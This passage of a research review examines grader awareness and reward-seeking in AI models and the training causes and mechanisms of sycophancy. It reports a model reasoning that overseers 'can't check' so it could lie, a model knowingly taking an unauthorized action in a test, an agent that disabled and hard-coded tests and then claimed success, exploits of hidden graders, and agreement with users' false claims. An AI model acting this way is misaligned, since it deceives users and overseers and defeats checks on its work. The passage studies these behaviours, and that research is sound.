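The second check should remove many of these errors, but a few remaining ones could be enough to produce a rate of 3%. Sampling can also miss the idea of a grader. If it was present at only 1% of an episode's tokens, 50 samples would catch it about 39% of the time. So the contrast between 24% and 3% is more trustworthy than either number.

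Anthropic checked the translations with a simpler tool, a *probe*. Its researchers recorded the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of a longer version that added, for example, that an AI judge would grade the style. Subtracting the first from the second gives a direction $v$ that should correspond to the idea of being graded. For an activation $h$ from a real episode, with $\bar h$ the average over all episodes, the probe's score is

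$$s = \cos(h-\bar h,\; v),$$

which is higher the more closely the activation points in that direction.

The scores were higher in high-risk environments than in low-risk ones, and within the high-risk group they were higher in episodes that the autoencoder had marked as grader-aware. This makes pure hallucination unlikely, though the two methods are not fully independent, since both used the same 50 tokens from each episode. A third method, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, did not find grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that the concept combines too many simpler ones for the available features to capture.

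Awareness grew during training, as it had in o3, and again mostly in the high-risk environments. Nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that searched only the written reasoning for references to instructions that weren't in the task also flagged more episodes over time, but far fewer than the autoencoder did.

Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the final Mythos 5, so the exact rates may not apply to it. The company did not change its training in response to concerns about grader awareness and never used probe scores as a training signal. The measurements are more credible because training did not reward the model for hiding the representation from the probes.

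### Hedges, self-praise and declarations of obedience

To test whether the awareness affected the model's output, Anthropic suppressed it. In *activation steering*, researchers add or subtract a direction while the model is writing. Here the change was roughly

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

at every layer, with $\alpha$ small enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered. The researchers built three versions of $v$. One came from a phrase about a training environment in which the assistant will be graded, and the other two from phrases about exploiting an AI judge. As a control, they also made a direction from two sentences about a train, one in which it arrived at the station and one in which it left.

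In the high-risk coding environments, the researchers measured three habits in how the model presented its work: flagging minor choices as judgment calls, praising its own conduct, and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. All three became less common when grader awareness was suppressed. The part of the reward that depended on behavior also fell, and it fell most with the most specifically targeted direction. The code seemed to the researchers to stay much the same, but they didn't measure this.

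These verbal tics were discussed earlier as examples of habit, but this result complicates that explanation. A strict habit would not depend on whether the model represents a grader. Here some of the style did depend on it, and the same style earned reward, which is what a model of the grader would produce.

A weakness of the experiment is that one direction came from a phrase about "using a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge". Mythos 5 has presumably read plenty of complaints about the phrases chatbots use to please AI judges, so subtracting that direction might suppress the style itself, with no belief about a grader involved. The direction built from the plain statement that the assistant will be graded is less open to this objection. Turning the awareness down also can't show whether the model adapts to a particular judge, and evidence of that would help. A model that took its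 judge into account should hedge *more* if it learned that the judge loved hedging, and say nothing about its own honesty if the judge disliked boasting.

Another of Anthropic's experiments points toward habit. Researchers made prompts from the training environments look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and borrowing parts of the software that surrounds the deployed model. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly. If the model hedged only because it thought of a grader, the hedging should have mostly persisted, as the awareness did. Some other feature of the training prompts must also trigger it, as Anthropic also concludes.

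So the style seems to have at least two causes: thinking about a grader, and surface features of the prompt that accompanied reward in training. Neither experiment measures how much each contributes.

Anthropic had two worries about grader awareness. A model might behave as trained only when it detects a grader, so the good behavior it learned in training would be missing in real use. Or it might learn a general tendency to exploit whatever counts as success. Anthropic found some evidence for the first, limited to style. It had no direct evidence on the second, and suggested testing it by steering the model toward grader awareness and checking whether it cheats more. Anthropic did not consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment, but it recommended monitoring.

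In some tests, the later Mythos 5.1 seemed aware that it was being tested but didn't adjust its behavior as one would expect. In one, its activations suggested that it believed the environment was fake and that it was supposed to refuse, but it complied anyway. In another, it apparently recognized a test of whether it would take an unauthorized action, then took the action.

### Do deployed models pursue reward?

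People who study these models and use them every day disagree about how much this matters outside training and testing. In the 2026 debate, the side that proposed the distinction between reflexes and the pursuit of reward argues that deployed models mostly show fixed habits. It says they pursue reward flexibly only when a task looks graded, with a terse goal, a sealed-off environment and a score at the end.

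The main example is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating spoiled METR's measurements. Yet some programmers who use such models all the time say they never or almost never see them cheat. They discuss a program's design with the model or ask it to change their code, and it does the work. A model that treated every conversation as an exam would keep searching for an answer key that doesn't exist and be close to useless. Since these models are useful, the argument goes, they can't be pursuing reward everywhere.

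An informal comparison supports this. A user who asked Claude models to improve something against a numerical score, often supplied by another AI judge, found that they focused too narrowly on the score and satisfied the letter of the rubric at the expense of its purpose. When the user removed the score and gave the model the rubric as a description of what they wanted, the results came much closer to what they had in mind, though the judge might have scored them slightly lower. Nobody has tested this systematically, but the theory predicts this sort of difference.

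Opponents object that the argument relies too much on personal experience. Other heavy users do see cheating in ordinary coding, and Redwood Research has described it at length. The real sessions that Transluce examined also include weakened checks, though it is unclear from them which mechanism was responsible. Contrastive finetuning also provides evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

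Another objection is that a pleasant discussion of software design may closely resemble something the model was scored on, since AI judges score open-ended work too. If the grader rewarded sensible advice there, a model pursuing reward would give it. The conversation may also give the model less to exploit, because what such a grader rewards is harder to guess than what a unit test checks.

The two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. The first side accepts that models adapt to graders when a task looks graded, and that how much cheating people see depends on how they use the models. The two sides still disagree about how often models pursue reward in real use and what triggers it.

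Habits best explain why a chatbot repeats a phrase right after agreeing that the user hates it. They also explain why Anthropic's edited prompts reduced hedging while most of the grader awareness remained. The pursuit of reward best explains exploits a model has to improvise, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's use of trial submissions to learn about hidden tests. Both accounts fit the drop in grader awareness from about 24% in the high-risk training environments to about 3% in real use. On one account, the drop shows the model switching modes. On the other, a grader the model isn't thinking about at that moment may still have shaped how it works.

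Another possible trigger is the length of unsupervised work. People who check in often tend to report good behavior, and people who leave agents running for hours report more cheating. In one account, a programmer told an agent to keep going until a few hundred tests passed. The agent later announced success, but it had disabled fifteen tests as impossible and hard-coded the answers to ten others. Redwood Research also noted that cheating seemed to become more likely as tasks took more agent labor. But we can't tell from everyday experience whether length itself is the cause, because long runs also look most like training episodes, with a fixed goal and nobody replying, and they give an agent more chances to get stuck.

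An experiment could test whether models cheat because a task looks graded or because no one is supervising them. Researchers could give a frozen model the same difficult coding job either as a conversation with a recognizable person or as a bare goal with a score, and run each version with frequent check-ins and with none. If the model cheated more when there was a score, regardless of the check-ins, that would favor the theory that models respond to the look of a graded task. If it cheated more when there were no check-ins, the score might be incidental. Announcing a new scoring rule partway through would then show whether the model was adapting to the scoring or repeating a habit.

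### Programs, AI judges and people

These transcripts involve several kinds of graders, and the models' words for them don't show which kind is meant. For example, o3 used both "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight in general, though the first sounds like people and the second like a machine.

o3 reasoned about programs as graders most clearly in coding tasks, where it considered which hidden tests might run after it submitted its work. In Log Falsification, it supposed that a language model might be rating how believable its answer was, then that the scoring might depend on certain keywords. This is still reasoning about a program, even if the program is rating believability.

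The test with the safety board involves people, though fictional ones. The late checkpoint concluded from its instructions that "they can't check", so it could lie. In the same passage, it worried that a hidden evaluation might compare its two sets of answers. The first thought is about what the board can see, which is one input to a model of its beliefs. The second is again about a possible automatic check, one outside the story.

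Mythos 5 did something similar in a medical scenario, where a system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin with no pharmacist on duty. The model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and asked itself what the correct behavior for the evaluation would be. It decided to raise the alarm but not change the prescription. The grader it had in mind was apparently the test's designer, and it was considering what that person would think was a good answer. A model concerned only for the patient might well have done the same, so we can't tell from the action how much thinking about the test affected the decision.

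Anthropic's steering results concern AI judges. The high-risk environments are defined as those where a model could exploit an AI judge, and two of the three directions came from phrases about doing so. In real use, however, users read the resulting hedges and self-praise. A programmer who reads that the agent has flagged a decision as a judgment call will probably infer that it weighed its other decisions with equal care. Digital Applied advises software teams not to read such remarks as pure diligence, since some are aimed at a judge. The programmer's inference may be false, and the model may benefit from it, even if the model never represented what the programmer would conclude.

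## How preference training rewards agreement with the user

A model can learn to agree with a user's mistake in much the same way that it can learn to praise itself when an AI judge scores its answers. If answers that agree with the user tend to score higher, training makes them more common, whatever the model computes when it produces them.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for an advantage for answers that agree with the user in the human comparisons used to train assistants of the time. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and fit with the user's beliefs. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many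 as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features of which response raters preferred, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%, so the data rewarded agreement only mildly.

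The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The tests were severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

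Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began. Some forms declined in *best-of-N* selection, where a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one.

### How optimization amplifies a small advantage

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases agreement and when it reduces it. Developers usually train for high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The policy that balances the two perfectly is the starting model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

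$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward reward, and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. The rate of agreement on a prompt is then

$$a(\beta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A\,e^{\beta r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}.$$

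Differentiating $e^{\beta r}$ with respect to $\beta$ brings down a factor of $r$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{da}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}_\beta[A\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[A]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(A, r),$$

where the averages run over the answers of the current policy $\pi_\beta$. Agreement rises for as long as it goes together with reward. Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals

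$$a(1-a)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}),$$

with $\bar r$ the average reward of each kind of answer. This has the same form as the equation in Meinke's toy model, with agreement in place of reasoning about reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 1.0 while every correction earns 0.5. With $\beta = 2$, the new rate is

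$$\frac{0.4\,e^{2}}{0.4\,e^{2} + 0.6\,e^{1}} \approx 0.64.$$

With $\beta = 10$ it would be 99%. But a model that starts by agreeing only 1% of the time reaches 2.7% at $\beta = 2$, because the factor $a(1-a)$ is so small. Training therefore adds little agreement to a model that is sure of its facts whatever the user believes.

In practice, rewards vary within each group, and a few exceptional answers can reverse the effect. Optimization at a given $\beta$ increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. Suppose agreeing answers always receive a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten receive 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, receives 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and weak optimization ($\beta = 0.5$) raises agreement from 40% to 45%. At $\beta = 2$, the excellent corrections gain so much weight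 that agreement falls to 11%. This is one possible reason why harder optimization doesn't always produce more sycophancy.

### From raters' choices to the reward

The reward advantage has to come from somewhere, and Shapira and colleagues trace it to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If $P$ is the probability that raters pick the agreeing answer from such a pair, the statistic that matters is the average of

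$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

over these pairs. When human choices fit the standard formula for reward models, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favor correction.

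Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. If they share the belief, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The paper conjectures this but doesn't test it.

Researchers measured how often open reward models score agreement with the user above correction. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Although this is a minority, it is large enough that training on these rewards could considerably amplify agreement.

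The figure is approximate. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the *correct* answer, and counting those prompts would make the figure too high.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a comparable result for five reward models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. A wrong suggestion from the user made the models favor the wrong answer on 22% to 55% of the questions they otherwise got right.

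### Preference data, judge instructions and user profiles

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, and counting it as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) presents a grader that first assesses whether the user's claim deserves agreement and then classifies the response. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

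They applied it to three collections of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
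| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the data don't support the claim that people reward flattery in all cases. That conclusion is fair for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, but less so for Chatbot Arena, where the advantage was largest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so this result fits the conjecture about prompt authors, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it. Rewarding agreement with valid claims could also teach a model to agree more generally.

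Bhattacharjee's team then removed human raters from training. They searched 3,602 values found in real conversations for 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. A Claude model wrote a rubric for each value without being told about sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric.

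After 1,000 training steps, versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained on the 20 rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap was positive for all 20 values and grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is small, given that the values were chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions.

A larger effect appeared without any further training. The researchers gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, each written for a particular fictional user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. So training may leave a tendency that depends on who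 the user appears to be. The next section examines what the model represents about that user.

### Sycophancy from comparisons that look neutral

Finding and deleting the comparisons that reward agreement may not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the data contained almost no such comparisons.

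They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data. Its preference training used *direct preference optimization*, which makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, pushed back with lines such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. Preference training raised the switch rate from 12% to 32%.

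Chosen answers in the preference data agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

The effect depended on which models had written the answers. In about half of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. As OLMo learned to resemble the large model and not the small one, it picked up this difference too, although the training examples rarely showed it. OLMo gave in 35% of the time after training on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help.

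This is a problem for the account that starts from biased raters, but not for the covariance result. Direct preference optimization has an implicit reward, which here is roughly the log of how many times more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given answer. When a user pushes back, that reward would favor giving in, even if nobody involved in the training preferred agreement. The experiments cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of test, so larger models may acquire the behavior differently.

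### The GPT-4o update as a change in weights

Commercial training combines several reward signals. Covariance adds up across them: if the total reward is $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r_2).$$

One reward signal can limit sycophancy until another outweighs it. Suppose a primary signal scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement, while users' thumbs-up ratings score agreement 0.6 higher than corrections. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, corrections score 0.20 higher overall. With equal weights, agreement scores 0.10 higher, and further optimization makes the model more sycophantic even though neither signal has changed.

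OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 fits this pattern: the thumbs signal helped weaken the primary reward signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspected that the combination made the model sycophantic. OpenAI reports no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

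The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had started to reward. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage. Some expert testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company edited the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over bad behavior even if user trials looked good.

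### Reducing the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from agreeing answers:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}\mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}\mid \text{correct}]}\right\}.$$

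In the earlier example this is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(e^2/e^1) = 0.5$. Both kinds of answer then earn 0.5, and agreement stays at 40%. The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires a program that reliably detects agreement with a *false* claim, and a policy may learn to exploit that program's errors. The researchers did not test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

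Editing the reward model itself is less dependable. *One Bias After Another* reports on removing the direction in a reward model's activations that corresponds to agreement. In one AllenAI model, this reduced the rate of siding with a wrong suggestion from 50% to 36% on MMLU but raised it from 76% to 89% on school mathematics.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

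GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new signal may not explain all of the improvement. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) added a confident false claim from a supposed expert to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 adopted the false answer 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 4%, but GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5, already did so 11% of the time or less.

Sycophancy in personal advice is harder to correct because there is often no right answer to reward. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model list the other people affected by a user's problem and judge which answers each would find unacceptable. If a user asked whether to let an AI write their conference reviews, those people might include the researchers who submitted the papers. Training then favored answers that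 nobody would find unacceptable.

Across four models, endorsement of users' stated intentions to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On general advice, the gap between the models' endorsement rate and human advisers' rate shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 points. The researchers trained and tested on the same kinds of prompts, so the effect on other conversations may be smaller. Some trained models also began to answer as if they were one of the people affected, describing their own hurt feelings, until an extra round of training stopped this. The method simulates people's reactions to produce the training data, but the trained model could do well just by habitually pushing back in disputes.

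### More agreement from an unchanged model

Best-of-$N$ selection can increase sycophancy without training the model that writes the answers. Shapira and colleagues separated the prompts on which their reward model favored agreement from those on which it favored correction, then used it to choose among $N$ answers from another model. As $N$ grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less so on the second. The model that wrote the answers can't have learned to seek approval, because it was the same throughout.

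In reinforcement learning, a correlation between agreement and reward is enough to make a model sycophantic. The same reward would reinforce guessing what the user wants to hear or deferring to anyone who sounds certain, so sycophancy in the trained model is not by itself evidence that the model seeks approval.

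## What makes a model agree with a user's false claim

What a model computes when it agrees with a user is a separate question from what its training rewarded. Suppose a model reliably names helium as the gas in party balloons, but answers hydrogen when a user writes "I believe the answer is hydrogen".

A model that agrees with a user's false claim may be seeking the user's approval, and so represent what this user would like to hear and answer accordingly. It may be treating the user's statement as evidence and revising its answer, as it would if a textbook gave a different one. Or it may have learned to repeat whatever answer the user endorses, without estimating how pleased the user will be or how likely the claim is to be true.

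If a model agrees with a user's false claim to win approval, it should agree less when the user will never see the answer. If it agrees because it treats the claim as evidence, it should give more weight to an expert's claim than to a layperson's, whether or not the user will see the answer. If it has only learned a simple habit of agreeing, neither change should affect its answers, though a more complex habit can produce the same behavior as approval-seeking or weighing evidence.

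*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues on conceptual grounds that language models do not seek approval, because a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage and models have no interests or social goals. Approval-seeking as used here, however, requires only that a model represent what the user will like and that its outputs depend on that representation. Researchers can test for both conditions.

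### The same false claim from different sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argued that the usual account of sycophancy puts too much emphasis on approval. *In-context updating* means revising an answer in light of information in the prompt. They think a model that defers to a user's false claim is doing this, but giving the claim more weight than its support justifies.

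One experiment tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It kept the questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, it used the one that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, found most plausible. The sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model called itself.

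The models adopted wrong answers from every kind of source, but they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models followed more accurate sources more often. Most models shifted toward an answer nearly as much when the user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool itself returned it.

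In another test, the user backed one wrong answer and an outside source backed a different one. The researchers swapped the two answers so that neither side always had the more tempting one. When the models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source that looked more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. An agent that mainly wanted to please the user would have sided with the user more often.

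Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance. This may be reasonable, since the acquaintance's view was secondhand ("I asked someone else, and they said..."). It could also be a remnant of approval-seeking or habit.

The evidence from smaller models is less clear. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, most with about 7 billion parameters. When a user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed a model's rate by at most 4.4 points. If the models had been weighing the opinion as evidence, they should have given the professor's more weight.

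Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found the opposite when the expert was someone other than the user. On medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer without a hint, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut its accuracy to 15%. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. Both studies included this model, so the difference must come from the prompts or the questions. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and had users state their own expertise, while Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the answer options and attributed it to a third person.

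If a model agrees more with sources described as more reliable, that favors the updating explanation, but it doesn't rule out habit. The model could have learned to lean toward any answer that appears near words like "textbook" or "90%". A harder test would use true-or-false questions and a source that is wrong 90% of the time. A model that weighs evidence should choose the opposite of what the source claims, while a model acting from habit would still lean toward the claim.

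### When only a private grader sees the answer

A user is also the audience for the answer, so Shapira and colleagues varied who would see it. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent factual grader would see the answer and that the user could never find out what it was. In both, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness and that the user's reactions would not affect scoring or training.

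A model that ignored these instructions would also have shown no difference between the conditions. To check for this, the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer and what determined the score. They also gave the models a side task with two choices, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. In other versions SAFE was always better, which would expose a model that chose RELAY whenever the user received the response. The models understood the audience condition and used it when it mattered to the task.

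The user's false claim moved the models toward the wrong answer about as much when only the grader would see the answer as when the user would. This is good evidence against a model that agrees to please the person reading. It is also evidence against a model that seeks approval only for the sake of reward, because that model would have had no reason to defer in either condition if it believed the prompt.

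It is less certain that the models believed it. A model can understand an instruction without believing it, and GPT-5.5 suspected a trap when Højmark and colleagues described a grader's preferences in a prompt. Contrastive documents could provide a stronger test by teaching one copy of a model that users see its answers and another copy that they don't.

The setting also discouraged flattery. The model was told that only correctness counted, and it could answer the exam question only with a letter, so it couldn't soften a correction or praise the user's reasoning. The result therefore applies to factual claims under these conditions. It also can't show whether the model agreed out of habit or updated on the user's claim, because a habit of agreement wouldn't depend on the audience either.

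### Wishes and empty arguments

In the same study, results from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are harder to explain as updating. Some prompts stated the user's view. Others expressed only a hope, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by an option. In a third set, the user disputed the model's answer with an empty argument, such as saying that "the relevant principle" pointed elsewhere.

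The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer. In the columns marked "cautioned", a system prompt told the model not to be overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims were correct.

| What the user offered | Llama | Llama, cautioned | Qwen | Qwen, cautioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A view | 57.4% | 21.8% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| A wish | 57.7% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 41.8% |
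| An empty argument | 89.7% | 79.2% | 72.1% | 70.1% |

A user's wish changed Llama's answer as often as a stated view did, and changed Qwen's more often than a stated view did, even though a wish is not evidence about which answer is true. A model that seeks approval would behave this way, but so would one that habitually complies with requests, since "Please let it be" followed by an option reads much like an instruction.

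The cautioned models did distinguish between kinds of pressure. Llama nearly stopped giving in to wishes but still gave in to most of the empty arguments. It apparently could tell a wish from an argument, but not a good argument from an empty one. The arguments came after the model had answered, so that row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The researchers didn't report testing wishes on the four frontier models, which would be a useful check on the updating explanation.

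### Attention heads that carry an opinion

Each layer of a model contains *attention heads*, small components that move information from one position in the text to another. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (September 2026) looked for the heads that bring the user's opinion to the position where the model writes its answer.

They used science questions that each model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option. They then replaced part of the model's activity in the run with the opinion by the corresponding activity from the plain run, a technique called *patching*. If $\Delta$ is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the wrong one, the recovery from a patch is

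$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

If the plain score is 4, the opinion lowers it to −2, and a patch raises it to 1, the recovery is 3/6, or half.

A patch could also have this effect by disrupting how the model normally chooses an answer. The researchers therefore added another condition, with no user opinion, in which they swapped the letters of two options, changing the correct answer from D to B, for example. Heads that mattered in this condition were involved in finding the answer, while heads that mattered only after a user stated an opinion probably carried that opinion.

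In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the final position around layer 12, but the model did not settle on an answer until layer 17. Patching four early heads, which the researchers call *opinion heads*, reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the opinion was spread over more heads.

The same heads carried the user's opinion in free-form questions, in two-turn conversations, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten most important heads were the same in each case. The heads therefore cannot simply be copying the user's words. They seem to carry a pointer that later layers use to look up the option the user prefers. When the researchers transplanted a head's output into an unrelated question, the old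 answer mostly did not transfer.

On this evidence, the user's opinion that the answer is hydrogen is already present when the model selects an answer, so the model doesn't first choose helium and then hide it. This fits updating and habit better than deliberate concealment, though an approval-seeking process could also choose the pleasing answer from the start.

The opinion heads may also not be specific to users. Chen and colleagues tested the base version of Llama, before any training as an assistant, with prompts that asserted a wrong answer without mentioning a user. Seven of the ten most important early heads matched those in the assistant version. But the assistant's ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in the assistant as in the base model, while the heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed. Training seems to have amplified an existing ability to use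 statements in the prompt. The researchers didn't test whether the same heads respond to a textbook's claim, which would show more directly whether the heads represent the user's belief or any asserted answer.

When the user pushed back without proposing another answer, as in "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user proposed one. Some of the other heads encoded the model's original correct answer and seemed to suppress it. So a model that adopts a user's answer and a model that drops its own may behave alike for different reasons. This comparison covers only Llama and Mistral, because Gemma rarely gave in to pushback without an alternative answer. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

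### Removing a thousand weights

If deference to users is a form of updating, damaging one should damage the other. To test this, Shapira and colleagues deleted weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much setting each weight $w$ to zero would change the loss $\ell$ on a sycophantic answer, using

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the answer less likely. They averaged this value over 512 cases in which the model had given in to a user, excluded the weights most important for ordinary answers, and set the top 1,000, about one weight in ten million, to zero.

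On new questions with the same kinds of prompts, Llama agreed with the user's false claim 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. Deleting random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Scores on general tests stayed close to the originals.

But the deletion also made both models less responsive to reliable sources, which had played no part in choosing the weights. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source shifted the log-odds of that answer by 6.14 before the deletion and by 2.86 afterward, a drop of 53%. The shift caused by a user's false claim, which the deletion was meant to reduce, fell by only 35%, from 5.59 to 3.63. Qwen did better, with its response to reliable sources falling by 25% and its response to false claims by 42%.

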